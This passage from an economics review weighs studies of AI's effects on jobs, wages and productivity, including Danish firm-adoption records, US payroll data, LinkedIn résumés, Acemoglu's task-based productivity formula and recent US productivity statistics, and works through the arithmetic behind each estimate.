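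Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a combined $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, so the estimate seems to mean that pay is 6.7 percent lower than it would have been. If a 3 percent raise had become a 2.8 percent raise, the loss on that salary would be about $140.

A loss of $4,800 is large for a technology that most firms had barely begun to use in 2024. The results by group make it harder to believe, because they show a fall of 24.3 percent for service workers and no significant effect on top earners. Few service jobs involve much use of Claude, so the estimate for service workers probably depends on a handful of occupations.

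The comparison group may also explain part of the result. Low-paid workers such as cooks and warehouse staff got unusually large raises after the pandemic, and few of them use Claude at work. Those raises would make pay in exposed occupations seem to fall behind.

Part of the contradiction with the ADP study could arise because Edlich and Slok compare whole occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small minority in these occupations, so a drop in their employment would hardly show. The ADP data also show slower pay growth in exposed jobs among people who stayed with the same firm, but the differences are small, and a 6.7 percent pay cut should have been visible in the records of millions of workers.

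### From 19 percent of a small group to a share of all jobs

The payroll study and the national surveys conflict less than they appear to in headlines, because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Young workers in those occupations therefore held 4.2 percent of the jobs in the sample.

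The second column of figures makes a rough adjustment for the whole country. It uses the CPS, which puts about 35 percent of young workers in the two most exposed fifths, and assumes that young workers hold the same share of jobs nationally as in the sample:

| | ADP sample | United States, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22–25, share of all jobs | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Share of them in exposed jobs | 57% | 35% |
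| Young workers in exposed jobs, share of all jobs | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| An 11 percent fall in that group, as a share of all jobs | 0.46% | 0.28% |
| The whole 21-point gap, as a share of all jobs | 0.89% | 0.54% |

The last row is the largest loss these figures can support. It assumes that AI caused the entire gap, that the gap is as wide nationally as in the ADP sample, and that none of the young people who missed out on exposed jobs found other work. Of about 160 million US jobs, 0.54 percent is roughly 870,000, or about 20,000 a month over 43 months. The government's estimate of monthly job growth can be wrong by more than 100,000 in either direction, so nobody would notice such a loss in a single month's figures.

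The true figure is probably much smaller. The gap in the American Community Survey was about a sixth as large as in the ADP data, which would reduce the loss to about 150,000 jobs over the whole period. In the ADP sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9 percent, a loss equal to only 0.14 percent of all jobs in the sample.

Job growth among other workers also hides the loss among the young. Employment of everyone else in the ADP sample grew by about 7 percent, and growth of 1 percent would have offset the whole gap among young workers. An aggregate regression would have to detect a change of about 0.01 percent of jobs a month in a series that interest rates, immigration and the business cycle move far more. Even if every worker aged 22 to 25 in an exposed job lost it and found no other, US employment would fall by about 2.6 percent, less than half as much as it fell between early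 2008 and early 2010.

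## Firms that adopt AI: Danish records and a 41-country study

Payroll records list what each person does, but not whether the employer uses AI. If firms are giving young programmers' work to AI, those jobs should disappear faster at firms that use AI than at similar firms that don't. Adoption records can test this because they show which firms use AI and roughly when they started, whereas an exposure score is the same for every programmer in the country.

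Firms choose whether to adopt AI. A fast-growing firm has more money for new tools and more reason to try them, so adopters may add jobs faster than other firms even if AI has no effect on hiring. Economists call this selection. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, find that larger Danish firms and those with better digital infrastructure are more likely to adopt AI.

Selection can change the sign of an estimate. Suppose a company increases its staff by 10 percent a year, then by 7 percent a year after adopting AI, while a competitor without AI grows by 2 percent a year throughout. The adopter now grows 5 percentage points faster than its competitor, which suggests that AI helps job growth, but 3 points slower than before, which suggests that AI hurts it.

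Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that Danish workers who use AI chatbots with their employer's encouragement earn about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither use them nor are encouraged to. That whole difference existed before ChatGPT's release.

Selection may also explain a finding from Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Firms that used AI heavily expanded their total and early-career headcount by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar firms that adopted more slowly, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. Harvard economists Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini replied that the data can't show whether AI led to the hiring or growing firms bought AI along with many other things. Even if AI caused the growth, some of it could have come from winning customers from competitors, which would then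 need fewer staff.

### Danish firms compared with their own past

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler of Denmark's central bank address selection by comparing each firm with its own earlier trend. They use the official survey of firms' use of information technology. The EU's statistics office dropped the survey's AI questions in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so the researchers can identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They match the survey to a monthly register of every wage payment in the country.

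Early adopters are useful to study because employment changes slowly and because the group of firms without AI to compare them with is shrinking. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) put it at 59 percent in September 2026. Firms that still avoid AI are probably unusual in other ways too.

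For each firm, the researchers fit a trend to employment in 2021 and 2022 and extend it forward. Then they measure how far actual employment is from that path each month, and compare adopters with firms in the same industry that report no AI use:

gap(t) = adopters' distance from their path(t) − non-adopters' distance from their path(t)

By late 2025, adopters had fallen about 11 percent further below their path than non-adopters had. The average hides large differences:

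| Group | Employment relative to trend |
|---|---|
| All 2023 adopters, after two years | −6% |
| All 2023 adopters, late 2025 | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff | −15% |
| Larger adopters | No significant change |
| AI-exposed occupations at adopters | −25% |
| Other occupations at adopters | −7% |
| Workers with under two years at the firm | −24% |

The adopters shrank relative to their path because they hired fewer people, not because they let more go. The fall was sharpest among young university graduates. The whole lower half of adopters grew more slowly than the lower half of non-adopters, so a few collapsing firms don't explain the fall, although the estimates for the very weakest firms are imprecise. The fastest-growing firms grew equally fast in both groups.

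Wages didn't respond, but an earlier version of the study, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), notes that a comparison between firms can't detect some wage changes. If AI lowers demand for bookkeepers across Denmark, their pay will fall equally at firms with and without AI, and the comparison will show no difference.

The employment result, like the shortfall in US white-collar jobs, depends on the extended trend. The base period is only two years long and covers the hiring boom after the pandemic. Suppose adopters grew 8 percent a year in the boom and would have slowed to 3 percent anyway, while non-adopters slowed from 3 to 2 percent. After three years, adopters would be about 13 percent below their extended trend and non-adopters about 3 percent below theirs. The gap would be about 10 points even if AI had no effect.

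Before 2023, adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically. This is less reassuring than in a typical difference-in-differences study, because the researchers fitted each firm's trend to those same months, which nearly guarantees a close match. The steady widening of the gap could come from either a lasting cut in hiring or a fitted trend that was too steep.

The differences between occupations are harder to explain by a boom alone. Large adopters kept their total headcount on trend but moved jobs out of exposed occupations and into others, as one would expect if AI were taking over some of the work. Bonin and colleagues still don't claim to have measured a causal effect, since a firm may choose its AI tools and its staffing as part of a single strategy. About half the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, so some may have cut hiring because of what they expected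 from AI, or for unrelated reasons.

### From smaller firms to the national total

Bonin and colleagues find that economy-wide employment is so far relatively unaffected, despite the 11 percent fall. Part of the explanation is that the 11 percent is an average across firms, not jobs. The earlier version weights firms so that the sample represents all Danish firms, and small firms count for a lot because there are so many of them. For example, if nine firms are each 15 percent below a path of 20 staff, and one firm with 1,000 staff is on its path, the average firm is 13.5 percent below its path, but only 27 of 1,180 jobs, or 2.3 percent, are missing.

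The adopters that shrank also employ few of Denmark's workers. Danish firms with at least ten employees employ about 2.4 million people. If small firms that adopted AI in 2023 employed 3 percent of them (an invented figure), a 15 percent shortfall in those firms' employment would be about 10,700 jobs, or 0.45 percent of the total. Spread over almost three years, that is about 300 jobs a month, too few to detect in a national series.

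Even those jobs may not be missing from the national total. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, said the figures suggested that workers who might have joined adopting firms had found jobs elsewhere. This is plausible, because hiring less doesn't directly put anyone out of work, and job seekers could find work at other firms. But a normal-looking national total can't confirm it, because the total would also look normal if a few thousand jobs were missing.

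The effects should be easier to see at the industry level. The earlier version of the study measures each industry's exposure as the share of its January 2023 jobs that were at firms that adopted AI that year. Industries with a higher share fell further below their trends, but adoption may not have been the reason.

An industry's employment is the sum of employment at its adopters and non-adopters, so its distance from trend splits exactly into two parts:

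industry's distance = non-adopters' distance + adopter share × (adopters' distance − non-adopters' distance)

The last term is the adoption part, the extra fall at adopters compared with other firms in their industry. Everything else is what the industry would have lost if its adopters had done only as badly as its non-adopters. Here are two invented industries, with numbers chosen to match the Danish result:

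| | Industry X | Industry Y | Y minus X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs at adopters | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Non-adopters' distance from trend | 0% | −6% | −6 points |
| Adopters' distance from trend | −5% | −11% | −6 points |
| Industry's distance from trend | −0.5% | −8.5% | −8 points |
| Part due to adopters' extra fall | −0.5% | −2.5% | −2 points |

In both industries, adopters fell 5 points further than their competitors. The more exposed industry did 8 points worse than the other, but adoption accounts for only 2 of those points, because firms without AI were shrinking there too. Bonin and colleagues find the same proportion in Denmark. About a quarter of the link between an industry's exposure and its job losses comes from adopters. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more firms that are shrinking whether or not they use AI.

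In the example, a regression of industry employment on AI adoption would overstate the effect on adopting firms. An additional 40 points of adoption goes with 8 points less employment, so the slope implies that an industry moving from no adopters to all adopters would lose 20 percent of its jobs. That is four times the actual 5 percent difference between adopters and their competitors. The national series does not show the effect on adopting firms at all.

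However, the split doesn't show how much of the job loss is due to AI, which could be more or less than a quarter. Some of the three quarters could come from AI, because a translation agency that never buys an AI tool can lose customers to chatbots, and a firm that says it doesn't use AI may have employees who do. Some of the other quarter could come from something else, such as the end of a boom that adopters had enjoyed more than their competitors.

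Annual data couldn't have distinguished the 6 percent fall after two years from no fall. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the kind of data most studies of adoption use, the confidence bands ran from about −8 to +5 percent.

### A Danish study that finds no change

Humlum and Vestergaard also studied Denmark but reached a different conclusion about jobs. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupations through December 2024. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

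Average earnings and hours didn't change. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction two years after the release. This also held for workers who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't change their hiring, headcount or wage bill relative to other workplaces.

Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the US payroll records where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the 19 percent gap. But the Danish decline didn't come from the workplaces that had adopted chatbots. If AI was replacing beginners at the firms that used it, early-career employment should have fallen more at those workplaces.

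The two Danish studies agree about pay but not about employment. Later data explain only part of the difference, because Bonin and colleagues already find a 6 percent employment shortfall after two years. The studies also compare different groups. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that encourage chatbots with workplaces that don't, but even where employers had taken no initiative, 41 percent of workers had used chatbots at work. Chatbot use in the comparison group makes any effect look smaller. Bonin and colleagues compare firms that report AI use with firms that report none.

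The treatment of trends may matter most. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate a separate trend for adopters over the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT, to keep older differences between adopters and non-adopters out of their 2 percent figure. They point out that this trend absorbs part of any effect that builds up gradually. For example, adopters were more likely to switch occupations, by about 4 percent of a full-time job in the monthly estimates for December 2024 but only 1.3 percent in the version with the trend. This method would also shrink a gap that widens steadily, like the one Bonin and colleagues find. The monthly estimates of earnings, which don't have this trend, rule out changes larger than 3 percent, so the finding on pay holds up fairly well with or without it.

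Humlum and Vestergaard also try to estimate the missing intercept. In their model of the labor market, adopters affect the pay and jobs of non-adopters only if their own pay and jobs change, so no change among adopters implies little change among everyone else. The 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark also stayed stable at 20 percent. They acknowledge that the model is weak on expectations. If firms with and without chatbots all stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, comparing them would not reveal the drop in hiring.

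### Fewer juniors or more seniors?

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) suggest that expectations also explain a fall in junior jobs in the United States. They use the LinkedIn résumés of about 66 million people at 281,000 firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms made up 3.7 percent of the sample but had about 16 percent of its jobs.

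Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell behind at adopters, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, and the gap was about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compare juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm equally, such as a drop in orders. This comparison also gives a gap of about 9 percent.

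They also test the main rival explanation, that adopters' junior jobs were unusually sensitive to interest rates. If so, those jobs should have responded more strongly to earlier monetary policy surprises, and there is no sign that they did. This test is better than assuming all firms respond alike, but like the payroll study's test, it can't account for the unusual overhiring before 2022.

The timing of the fall is another reason to doubt that AI use caused it. The fall begins in the first quarter of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the adopters include firms that didn't advertise an integrator job until 2024 or 2025. Few of them could have handed junior work to AI that early. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring for roles they expected to automate soon, though they can't test this directly with their data. If those expectations were too optimistic, the fall could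 be temporary. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead date each firm's adoption from its first integrator advertisement, junior employment begins to fall about two quarters later and is 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This pattern fits an effect of actual use better.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, study the same question in 41 countries, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records. They also infer adoption from job advertisements that involve generative AI. To reduce selection, they look at the foreign affiliates of companies that adopt AI. A Brazilian subsidiary of an American company may get AI tools because headquarters chose them, for reasons unrelated to the Brazilian labor market. This doesn't remove selection completely, since a multinational that is expanding everywhere might adopt AI and hire more people in Brazil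 as part of the same plan.

Affiliates of adopters reduced the junior share of their workforce compared with similar affiliates of other companies. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that over five years, senior employment at adopters rose by 6.7 percent, junior employment fell by 3 percent and the junior share fell by 1.9 percentage points. These figures are consistent with juniors making up about 28 percent of staff at the start and total headcount rising by about 4 percent. In that case, the growth in senior jobs alone would have caused about two thirds of the drop in the junior share.

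Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model explains such changes with two forces:

change in demand for a group of workers = firm-wide productivity effect + change in that group's tasks

The productivity effect, the extra demand for labor that comes from cheaper production, is the same for everyone in the firm. The effect of gaining or losing tasks differs between groups. For example, juniors might lose the task of drafting reports, while seniors gain the task of checking the AI's drafts.

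Employment figures alone can't separate the productivity effect from the effect of changes in tasks. If seniors' tasks hadn't changed, the productivity effect would account for their whole 6.7 percent gain, and the change in juniors' tasks would have reduced demand for juniors by 9.7 percent. If the productivity effect were only 2 percent, new tasks would have added 4.7 percent to the demand for seniors and lost tasks would have taken 5 percent from the demand for juniors. Distinguishing between such possibilities requires further assumptions in the model, and Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe the result as suggestive evidence of modest productivity gains. The size of the productivity effect matters for forecasts, because AI is much more likely to raise total employment if it makes firms grow than if it only moves tasks from juniors to seniors.

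| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Total jobs at adopters | Junior or young workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023 | 11% lower by late 2025, all from small firms | Fall more than others |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots by late 2024 | No change | No change relative to other workplaces |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms that advertised for a GenAI integrator | Not the focus | About 9% lower after six quarters |
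| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Foreign affiliates of companies whose job postings involve generative AI | Modest growth | Smaller share of staff, mostly because seniors grew |

All but Humlum and Vestergaard find that juniors or young workers lost ground at adopters. Differences in how the studies detect adoption probably explain much of their disagreement about total jobs. A firm that advertises a job involving generative AI is already hiring, so job postings are more likely to pick out growing firms, and such jobs probably go more often to experienced people. The Danish survey also counts as adopters firms that buy a few chatbot subscriptions and stop recruiting. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), which also uses job postings, finds that adopters are expanding, mostly in senior roles, even though employment is growing more slowly in exposed occupations.

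Firm size may explain much of the remaining difference. Companies with foreign affiliates are mostly large, and the large adopters in the Danish data didn't shrink either. They employed about as many people as expected from their earlier growth and moved jobs out of exposed occupations, much as the affiliates did with their junior staff.

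## Economy-wide estimates built from tasks and national accounts

Applying the results of studies of adopting firms to a whole country requires extra assumptions. Some economists therefore use a model instead of a regression. They specify how AI would affect the economy, take the model's inputs from experiments and surveys, and calculate the national total.

The best-known calculation of this kind is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated in April 2024. It predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 1 percent over ten years.

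### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu relied on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises TFP by the size of the improvement times the activity's weight in the economy. Applied to tasks, this gives:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Suppose firms spend $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce everything it did before for $99, and the labor and machines worth the other dollar can make something else. The gain is about 1 percent, or 5 percent × 20 percent. Because prices in a competitive economy reflect what each activity is worth, this estimate doesn't require knowing which firms improved or how their customers responded.

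Acemoglu split each part of the formula in two:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

In one estimate, about 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by value, are exposed to AI. Firms would find AI worth paying for in 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI would cut labor costs in these tasks by 27 percent, the average from an experiment on office writing and a study of customer support. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of the tasks' costs, so their total costs would fall by 14.4 percent. Multiplying this saving by the 4.6 percent share of tasks gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year.

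The April 2024 draft had a slightly higher figure, 0.71 percent. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Acemoglu lowered it to about 0.55 percent to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. An example is finding the cause of a persistent cough, where the right answer depends on the patient and is hard to check.

### Changing the inputs

Every input is open to challenge, and newer evidence suggests that most of them were too low.

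The 27 percent labor saving is still within the range of measured effects. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put productivity gains at 15 to 30 percent in field experiments and 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials. Newer models may save more labor. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short work tasks, with either no AI or one of 13 language models. At a fixed price per task, those with AI earned about 80 percent more per minute, so they needed roughly 45 percent less time.

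The estimate that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth handing to AI came from a study of computer vision, where a firm had to pay for its own system. Most firms can use a language model for the price of a subscription, so the overall share is probably higher.

The exposure figure dates from 2023, when people mostly used language models as chatbots. Agents, which carry out several steps and operate other software, can do more tasks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that in an October 2026 interview Acemoglu acknowledged that agents had arrived faster than he expected, but still thought firms were slow to adopt AI in production.

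The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, then three together. The 50 and 40 percent figures are assumptions chosen to show how sensitive the formula is to its inputs.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labor saving of 15% (low end of field experiments) | 0.37% |
| Labor saving of 45% (Merali's experiment) | 1.1% |
| AI is worth paying for in 50% of exposed tasks | 1.4% |
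| AI can affect 40% of tasks | 1.3% |
| The last three changes together | 4.8% |

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs. None of the three changes much more than doubles its input, but together they multiply the answer by seven. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, so they expect AI to raise productivity about as much in one year as Acemoglu does in ten.

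Merali forecasts a gain of about 20 percent over a decade by allowing for better models. In the experiment, each year of model progress cut the time per task by another 8 percent. If that continued for ten years, a task would take 43 percent as long as it does with today's models. But faster work on the 4.6 percent of tasks in Acemoglu's estimate can't produce a 20 percent gain. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the saving would be 0.046 × 0.535 (his labor share), or 2.5 percent. At that labor share, a 20 percent gain requires AI to affect at least 37 percent of all tasks. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how far AI spreads, and an experiment that gives people an AI model can't measure that.

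Another way to check Acemoglu's figure is to ask workers how much time AI saves them. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, summarizes a 2024 survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming in which workers reported saving about 1.4 percent of all work hours, counting the hours of people who didn't use AI. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of costs, so this is a cost saving of about 0.75 percent. If workers had turned all this time into extra output, the United States would have passed Acemoglu's ten-year figure in 2024.

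Workers probably didn't turn all the time they reported saving into extra output. Some may have taken the time as a break, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with early 2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the result is better evidence about self-reports than about AI today. Imas also cites a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, over 80 percent of whom said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years.

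### Does a smaller labor share mean lower wages?

A TFP gain can go to workers or to the owners of capital. The average hourly wage is labor's share times output per hour. Like the wage bill, it can rise while labor's share falls, provided output per hour grows enough.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this has been the usual outcome. They assume a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, so doubling labor and capital doubles output. They prove that the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. Workers get nothing if the labor share is zero, but if it is very high, production makes little use of machines and there is less output to divide. If the actual share is above the wage-maximizing level, more automation raises wages.

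To find out which side of the peak countries are on, they fit a standard production function to national accounts for the United States and 11 other industrialized countries. They conclude that the labor share is too high to maximize wages in all 12. In the US estimate, a 1 percent fall in the labor share (from 60 to 59.4, for example) raises wages by 2.4 percent, and the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019. In the other countries the labor share rose slightly after 1995, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 percent. The evidence that a falling share raised wages over a long period comes only from the United States.

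The result depends on the two assumptions. If the labor share falls because firms gain market power and raise their prices, output per hour may not rise. If it stays the same, a fall in the share from 60 to 58 percent would cut a $48 wage to $46.40. Autor and Kausik agree that wages would fall in this case. Autor has co-written research that links the falling US labor share to the growth of a few dominant firms, so the case is plausible.

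Constant returns are doubtful for AI. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, so output can more than double when inputs double. Output per hour and the best labor share would then depend on the size of the economy as well as on capital per hour. Competition also can't be perfect, because a developer has to charge more than the cost of serving one more customer to recover the cost of training.

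A more technical problem is that the estimate's sign depends on the units used to measure capital. The equation holds TFP fixed while the labor share changes, and its main term is 1 − labor share × log(capital per hour). The US estimate implies about $180 of capital per hour of work. The log of 180 is 5.2, so with a labor share of 62 percent the term is −2.2, and a lower share raises wages. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the log of 0.18 is −1.7, so the term is +2.1, and a lower share reduces wages. The theorem still holds for any given set of technologies, but the 16 percent figure deserves little weight unless there is a reason to prefer one unit.

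Their method also relies on an aggregate regression, which estimates one parameter in levels from 65 annual US observations. Capital per hour grew throughout that period, so spurious regression is a risk here too.

### A model in which AI makes tasks easier

Average wages can rise while many people's wages fall. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model workers who differ in five kinds of skill, choose an occupation, and learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them. They estimate how skills affect pay from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. They use language models to rate what AI could do to each task, and calculate what wages would be once everyone has adjusted.

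AI can change a task in three ways in this model. It can make the worker faster (augmentation), do the task itself (automation), or lower the skill the task requires (simplification). As an example of simplification, if AI drafts the legal wording of a contract, a clerk with no legal training might be able to prepare one. The clerk gains a lot, but the lawyer who could already do it gains little and has a new competitor.

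In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent. The 90–10 ratio, which is the pay of someone near the top divided by the pay of someone near the bottom, falls by 24 percent. If those two people earned $60 and $15 an hour, the ratio would drop from 4 to about 3. Simplification causes most of the fall in inequality, while augmentation and automation cause most of the rise in average pay.

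These figures assume that every worker uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs, which are higher for less skilled workers, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. They estimate these costs from current adoption, so the wage gain could range from almost nothing to 28 percent depending on how quickly the tools get easier to use.

Experiments partly support the idea that AI helps less skilled people most. In one trial with 1,174 adults in Argentina, an AI assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on a business task. But in a five-month trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, those who were already successful did about 15 percent better with AI advice, while weaker ones did 8 to 10 percent worse. Most experiments also use short, well-defined tasks, where AI help is easiest to follow.

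The fall in junior jobs at firms that adopt AI is harder to explain with this model. If AI lets less experienced people do harder work, firms should want more of them, unless one senior worker with AI can do the easier work too. The model is also better suited to predicting pay than unemployment because it assumes that wages adjust until markets clear.

It predicts that the occupations that gain the most workers are often those where relative pay falls the most, because simplification lets more people do the work. A regression on employment alone would make these occupations appear to have benefited from AI.

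### Has US productivity already sped up?

These models predict higher productivity, and US productivity has grown faster in recent years. Output per hour grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If AI caused the whole 1.1-point difference, its annual effect would be more than 15 times what Acemoglu predicted.

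Quarterly productivity growth is too volatile to show much about AI's effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports 3.6 percent in the third. Growth over four quarters is steadier. The bureau first estimated it at 2.8 percent for the end of 2025, and it was 2.1 percent by the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity growth therefore seems to have slowed a little while AI use was spreading.

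Economists disagree about how much of the pickup is due to AI. Imas reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on the payroll study, sees AI's effect in the 2025 figures. A revision removed about 403,000 jobs from the official count while output stayed strong, which left productivity growth at roughly 2.7 percent. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, doubted that AI was visible in the data until March 2026. In Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Furman credits AI with a total of perhaps only 0.5 points of growth since 2019.

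CSIS instead attributes the same combination of steady output and fewer workers to the end of labor hoarding. Output has grown about as fast as it did before the pandemic, while growth in hours worked has slowed by about 1.3 points a year. Many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return, then let their workforces shrink. Output per hour rises in such a period even if technology does not improve, as happened after the 2009 recession. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year.

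Labor-saving AI would also slow growth in hours, so the accounting alone can't settle the question. Comparing industries gives better evidence. Growth in hours slowed most after 2021 in the industries that had held on to the most workers until then. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million Claude conversations, predicted where it slowed most. But the industry productivity data end in 2024, and CSIS says its test rules out only effects large enough to move whole industries by then. The comparison would also miss any effect that all industries share.

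A second adjustment removes the extra output that comes from using the same workers and machines harder, as one check in the British patent study did. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series with this adjustment. It grew just 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5 percent. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, uses the bank's data to compare longer periods:

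| Growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

TFP accounts for only about 0.2 points of the one-point pickup in output per hour. Much of the rest came from more capital per worker and heavier use of machines and staff. If AI caused the whole increase in TFP growth, the gain in a little over three years would be about 0.65 percent, which is Acemoglu's estimate for ten years. But 0.2 points is a small difference between two residuals and could easily have another cause. There is no sign in the industry data that it came from AI. Li finds that professional services, where AI adoption is high, added more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education, which also adopted AI early, did not.

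Li finds that capital contributed more, and CSIS finds that capital grew more slowly. Both can be true because hours worked changed too. Suppose capital growth slows from 2.5 to 2.2 percent a year while growth in hours slows from 1.5 to 0.2 percent. Capital per hour then grows 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, mainly because there are fewer new workers to share the equipment.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause of the productivity pickup, which began before most companies had adopted AI, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has older causes.

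It may be too early for these figures to show a boom even if one has begun. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a lasting period of fast growth, and puts it at 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the same model gives similarly mixed results for the computer boom, which was already under way. That is a reason not to dismiss AI based on the current numbers, though mixed results can also occur when no boom follows.

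In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the US federal budget, added a productivity gain from AI to its projections for the first time. CSIS estimates that if the pickup in productivity proves temporary, federal borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than expected.

### What a task model leaves out

Unlike an aggregate regression, a task model specifies how AI is supposed to affect the economy. A critic of Acemoglu can say which of his four inputs is wrong and run an experiment to measure it, which isn't possible with the slope from a regression of wages on AI investment. The model also produces a national total, so it avoids the missing-intercept problem of comparisons between groups.

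Acemoglu's formula values AI only by how much cheaper it makes existing tasks, so it leaves out gains from new tasks and products, which may already matter. In the Danish survey of chatbot use, about 8 percent of users said they had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. The figure was 17 percent at firms that actively encouraged AI. In another survey that Imas describes, nearly 750 US finance chiefs expected AI's gains to come more from new products and better access to customers than from lower costs.

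The formula also assumes that time saved on a task becomes output. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for a colleague to review it, and the firm may sell no more software until it changes how the whole team works. That reorganization takes money and staff time, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity can therefore fall at first and rise later, which economists call the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors estimated that the level of US TFP would be 15.9 percent above the official figure if it included this uncounted investment related to computers and software. The J-curve is one explanation for the lag that Solow joked about.

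The inputs can go out of date faster than researchers can measure them. Acemoglu took his labor saving from studies of models released by early 2023 and applied it to the following ten years. Merali tries to include progress in the formula by using 8 percent a year, but this assumes that progress continues at the same pace and that people keep up with it. In the experiment, better models produced better work on their own, but the quality of the work people did with them stayed about the same.

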